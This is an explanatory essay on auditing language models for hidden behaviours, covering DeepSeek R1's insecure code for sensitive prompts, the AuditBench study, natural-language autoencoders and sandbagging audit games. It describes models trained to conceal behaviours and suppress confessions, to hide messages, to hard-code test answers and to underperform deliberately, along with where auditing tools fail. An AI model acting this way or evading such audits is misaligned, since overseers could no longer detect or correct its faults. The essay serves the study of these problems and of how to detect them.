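Repeated testing can establish that the behaviour exists. Open weights help because outsiders can run the same file thousands of times without the developer's filters or permission. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2%, a tester needs about 410 answers in each condition. No single customer would notice the difference, and one flawed program would not reveal it, since R1 also writes flawed programs for everyone else.

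Weights and activations are most useful for finding the mechanism. An investigator could look for a direction that represents political sensitivity in R1, remove it while the model writes code for Tibet, and see whether the rate of vulnerable code falls back towards 19%. Removing random directions would serve as a control. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, a direction for broad misalignment should also be more active on the Tibet prompts than on the same prompts with "based in the USA".

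Existing results give some reason to doubt that censorship and insecure code have exactly the same cause. Casademunt and colleagues left the Llama-based R1 out of their test because it made far fewer false statements than the full R1, but CrowdStrike often found a stronger bias in the Llama-based model's code than in the full R1's. This is only weak evidence, because the two teams measured different things.

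Even a complete account of the mechanism would not show whether the developer intended it. DeepSeek's staff could have written examples that pair Tibet with bad code, or the pairing could have emerged from training on something else. Either could in principle produce the same weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. Their comparison also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, which does not show that Meta put it there deliberately. Rager and colleagues state that their crawler cannot distinguish deliberate training from accidental generalisation without access to the data.

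The best evidence that the censorship is intentional comes from outside the models. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion, so developers have a clear reason to train models to censor. Some of the false answers could still come from censored web pages in the pretraining data. The rules give developers no comparable reason to train models to write insecure code for Uyghurs.

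Training records could settle much of this. With Tulu 3, anyone can check whether a refusal matches a topic in the safety data or arose by itself. For R1, it would help to have the fine-tuning examples, the instructions to the people or models that graded answers, and copies of the model saved between training stages, which would show when the difference in code first appeared. If no fine-tuning example connected the sensitive subjects with code, deliberate planting would be much less likely. Internal test results would show whether DeepSeek knew about the effect when it released the model. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some of these records may exist but be unavailable to outside researchers.

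## AuditBench: thirteen tool set-ups tested on 56 models

Most of the experiments so far tested a few methods on models made for the purpose, so their success rates do not show which tool an investigator should try first. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had one automated investigator audit the same 56 open models with each of 12 tools. The investigator succeeded most often with tools that only change the prompt. Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly on the models that were already easiest to audit.

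### Fourteen behaviours, implanted in four ways

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattering the user or growing more peppy as the chat goes on. Others appear only in certain situations. One model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is writing training data. None of the behaviours is triggered by an arbitrary secret string, unlike those of many sleeper agents.

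Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make a model unusually easy to interpret, so the researchers implanted every behaviour in two ways. First, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Second, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behaviour, which gave it descriptions of itself instead of examples of what to do.

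Many of the models then confessed to their behaviour when asked. To stop this, the researchers built a program that searched for prompts and prefilled answers that produced confessions. They had a language model rewrite the confessions to remove anything revealing, then trained on the results using either supervised fine-tuning, which only teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

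### The investigator and its ten guesses

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always write system prompts for the suspect model and talk to it, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it has to submit ten predictions, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the real behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each pairing of model and set-up, or 896 per set-up and 11,648 in all.

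This scoring is generous because an investigation can count as successful even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. Someone who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which prediction to believe. The benchmark also includes no models without hidden behaviors, so it can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one.

Six of the black-box tools are basic and automated versions of three methods: prefilling the answer, having the model write the user's turn, and having it continue plain text without chat markers. The investigator writes its own inputs in the basic versions, while in the automated ones a second language model writes a varied set, runs them all and returns the results together. A seventh tool gives the investigator conversations recorded beforehand by Petri, an Anthropic program that puts models through worrying scenarios.

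The remaining five tools are white-box. The logit lens and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) decode layer-50 activations from 50 general questions, after filters remove the noisiest positions. Two steering tools show the tested model's normal answer next to a steered one. One steers towards honesty, and the other steers along the difference between prefills that invite a confession and ordinary prefills. The fifth tool is an activation oracle.

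### Models that put activations into words

Activation oracles, which answered questions about the Taboo models' activations, take an activation as input in place of a token. Researchers need to train them on questions with known answers, and can do so by taking activations from a conversation whose opening instruction settles the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle is given one activation from the conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user, and training rewards an answer that mentions logical paradoxes. Researchers often first train oracles to reproduce the words that came just before the activation.

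An investigator needs the oracle for questions that nobody can answer yet, so its usefulness depends on whether its training carries over to them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. The oracles also confidently made things up. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave the irrelevant explanation that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The wording of a question indicates what sort of answer would sound right, so a leading question can produce a plausible invention.

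Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, do without questions. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of |h − reconstructor(z)|²

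and the researchers report how much better the reconstruction is than simply guessing the average activation every time:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − average h|²

Suppose an activation with two numbers is (2, 1), the average activation is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.4, 0.6). The squared error is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Guessing the average would give a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, so the text explains 1 − 0.52/2 = 74% for this activation.

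The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. An NLA thus begins by imitating another model's guesses about what goes on inside a model. They accept that this introduces biases, which they haven't studied carefully. After this stage, the NLA usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning then raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

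The researchers checked whether the explanations carried information in a private code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in what the words mean. They also edited explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than an edit that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a plan for a rhyme, because that steering could simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse".

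NLAs still invent details at a substantial rate, and longer training does not reduce that rate. One NLA's description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Anyone can check a quotation against the passage, but there is no such check for claims about the model's intentions, which are usually what an auditor wants to know about.

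Training records can sometimes confirm what a reading of a model's activations suggests. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, and its NLA showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. An outsider with only the weights could have formed the same suspicion but could not have checked the training data to confirm it.

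### An audit without the training data

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs on a Claude Haiku 3.5 version of the bias-pleasing model from the company's auditing game. An automated auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the faults of reward models. With an NLA and no training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

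This is close to the position of someone who has downloaded a model. The result was clearly better than with earlier tools, though the auditor still failed in about six audits out of seven. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA placed two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An outsider without that earlier work would have to train NLAs at several layers.

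Access to the training data could make these tools unnecessary. Auditors who could search the pretraining documents often found the invented research paper behind the scheme almost at once, by searching for a term like "reward model". The NLA gave them no further advantage.

Anthropic has released its code and ready-made NLAs for several open models, including Gemma 3 27B. For that model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Reading is also slow because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. A full reading of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that some information cannot be put into words, and give the example of a backdoored model that cannot describe its own trigger.

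Another approach trains the suspect model to describe itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an existing "introspection adapter", a small set of added weights that other researchers had trained on many model organisms with known behaviours. On their versions of Qwen3-14B, it reported some hidden behaviours every time and others never. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński also trained their own adapter, which detected all seven behaviours and reported false ones about half as often. But it has to be trained on the suspect model's fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

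### What each tool added

AuditBench came out before NLAs, so activation oracles are the only tool of this kind in its results. The table shows how often one of the investigator's ten predictions was right, averaged over all 56 models.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, automated | 53.2% |
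| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Chat alone did fairly well because some behaviours are hard to miss. Constant flattery, for example, is visible in a model's replies even if the model never confesses to it. The logit lens and the SAE helped little on any kind of model. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector were the best white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

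The effect of the white-box tools varied with how the models were trained. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions, the easiest group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, or about 15 more successes in a set of 224 investigations. On models trained on conversations and then on rewritten confessions, they made almost no difference, with both rates around 34%. On models that had been through KTO, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. In the conversation-trained KTO group, which was the hardest, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

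The winning tool's success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Automated text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations on the two document-trained groups. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's faults will tend to write something similar when asked to continue plain text. Few developers would train a model on written descriptions of a flaw they wanted to hide, so 31% is probably the better estimate of how often the tool would find a flaw that a model picked up from examples.

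The three best tools are still easier to use with open weights because, like prefilling on the Taboo models, they need control over the exact text that the model continues.

### One behaviour that the activations revealed and one that they did not

White-box tools did best on a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using an SAE and 14 using activation oracles. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model's objections were selective. The activations led it to this behaviour without anyone telling it to look at regulation.

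The jump from 1 to 14 makes this case look more impressive than it is. Automated prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs without access to activations. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had set aside to develop the tools, and they tuned the filters and settings partly by checking whether the output pointed to the model's known behaviour. Six of the 14 models in the easiest group come from that development set, so the white-box gain in that group may be somewhat inflated.

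The model that praises Anthropic's researchers gave the opposite result. The investigator rarely identified the behaviour through chat, and no white-box tool helped, probably because the SAE, lens and oracle all read activations from general questions, which give the model no opportunity to favour anyone. With the tool that has the model write the user's turn, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator posed as staff from different AI companies and compared the feedback. Microsoft's scanner exploits a similar weakness by getting a poisoned model to recite its training examples.

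### Evidence that did not lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that several tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it accounts for much of the difference between the basic and automated tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often defeated the purpose by supplying words that the model would probably have written anyway.

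Evidence can also mislead an investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Petri helped with the model that gives in to users who are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. On the model that withholds information to protect animals, successful runs fell from 60 to 37.

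Honesty steering hurt performance most because it made models produce false confessions of misalignment. The investigator saw a harmless unsteered answer next to a steered confession and pursued the difference as a lead. On the easiest group of models, this lowered its score by 11 percentage points compared with chat alone. Applying the same vector to a clean model would show which confessions steering produces when there is no misalignment, but AuditBench does not include a clean model.

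In other runs the investigator had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. Checking a hypothesis takes only a few prompts, but the investigator has to think of it first. One model writes code that recognises the test cases of an impossible problem and returns the expected answers. The SAE returned a feature for this model described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never set an impossible problem. Petri's summaries explicitly described the increasingly peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

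Some of this is due to the investigator rather than the tools. A stronger model, or a person who knows how to read SAE features, might have inferred hard-coded answers from test-case formats, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The SAE's low score therefore shows what a small agent could do with it in 25,000 tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that their models are all narrow fine-tunes, and so may still carry readable traces of that training. Llama's own quirks complicate the scoring, because an investigator gets no credit for finding a real fault that the researchers did not implant. All the main results come from one base model, though the team has also released versions made from Qwen 3 14B.

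### Hidden ability

Every behaviour in AuditBench appears in the model's answers once someone asks the right question. Black-box tools are less effective when a model hides what it can do. Deliberately performing badly on a test is called sandbagging. In December 2025, Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team then had to identify them.

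Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The red team had trained these models to imitate a weaker one, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The blue team could also examine the models' internals but still could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

Further training was more useful. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. But a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to know its full ability more than whether it was sandbagging. Anyone with the weights can run this training.

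### Nanda and Lindsey on what interpretability can promise

Neel Nanda addressed the general question before either study appeared, in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. As quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), he is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still thinks the work is worth funding because it can help with the systems that come before superintelligence.

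AuditBench's two contrasting models show why a failed search says so little. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and an activation oracle turns up nothing. If the behaviour would be as easy to find as the opposition to regulation, which the oracle revealed in 14 of 16 runs, the chance that it exists falls to about 11%:

0.5 × 2/16 / (0.5 × 2/16 + 0.5) ≈ 0.11

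If the behaviour would be as hard to find as the favouritism towards Anthropic, where the oracle did not help, the chance stays near 50%. This assumes that the oracle never gives a false positive. Someone who doesn't know what behaviour to expect cannot tell which figure applies.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind accordingly gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models and turned to problems where it could measure progress, as it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

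Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because the text a model writes is becoming a poorer guide to its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

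If this continues, AuditBench's ranking may not last, because black-box tools can only find what a model can be made to write. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent. Anthropic already runs such monitors on its own models, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
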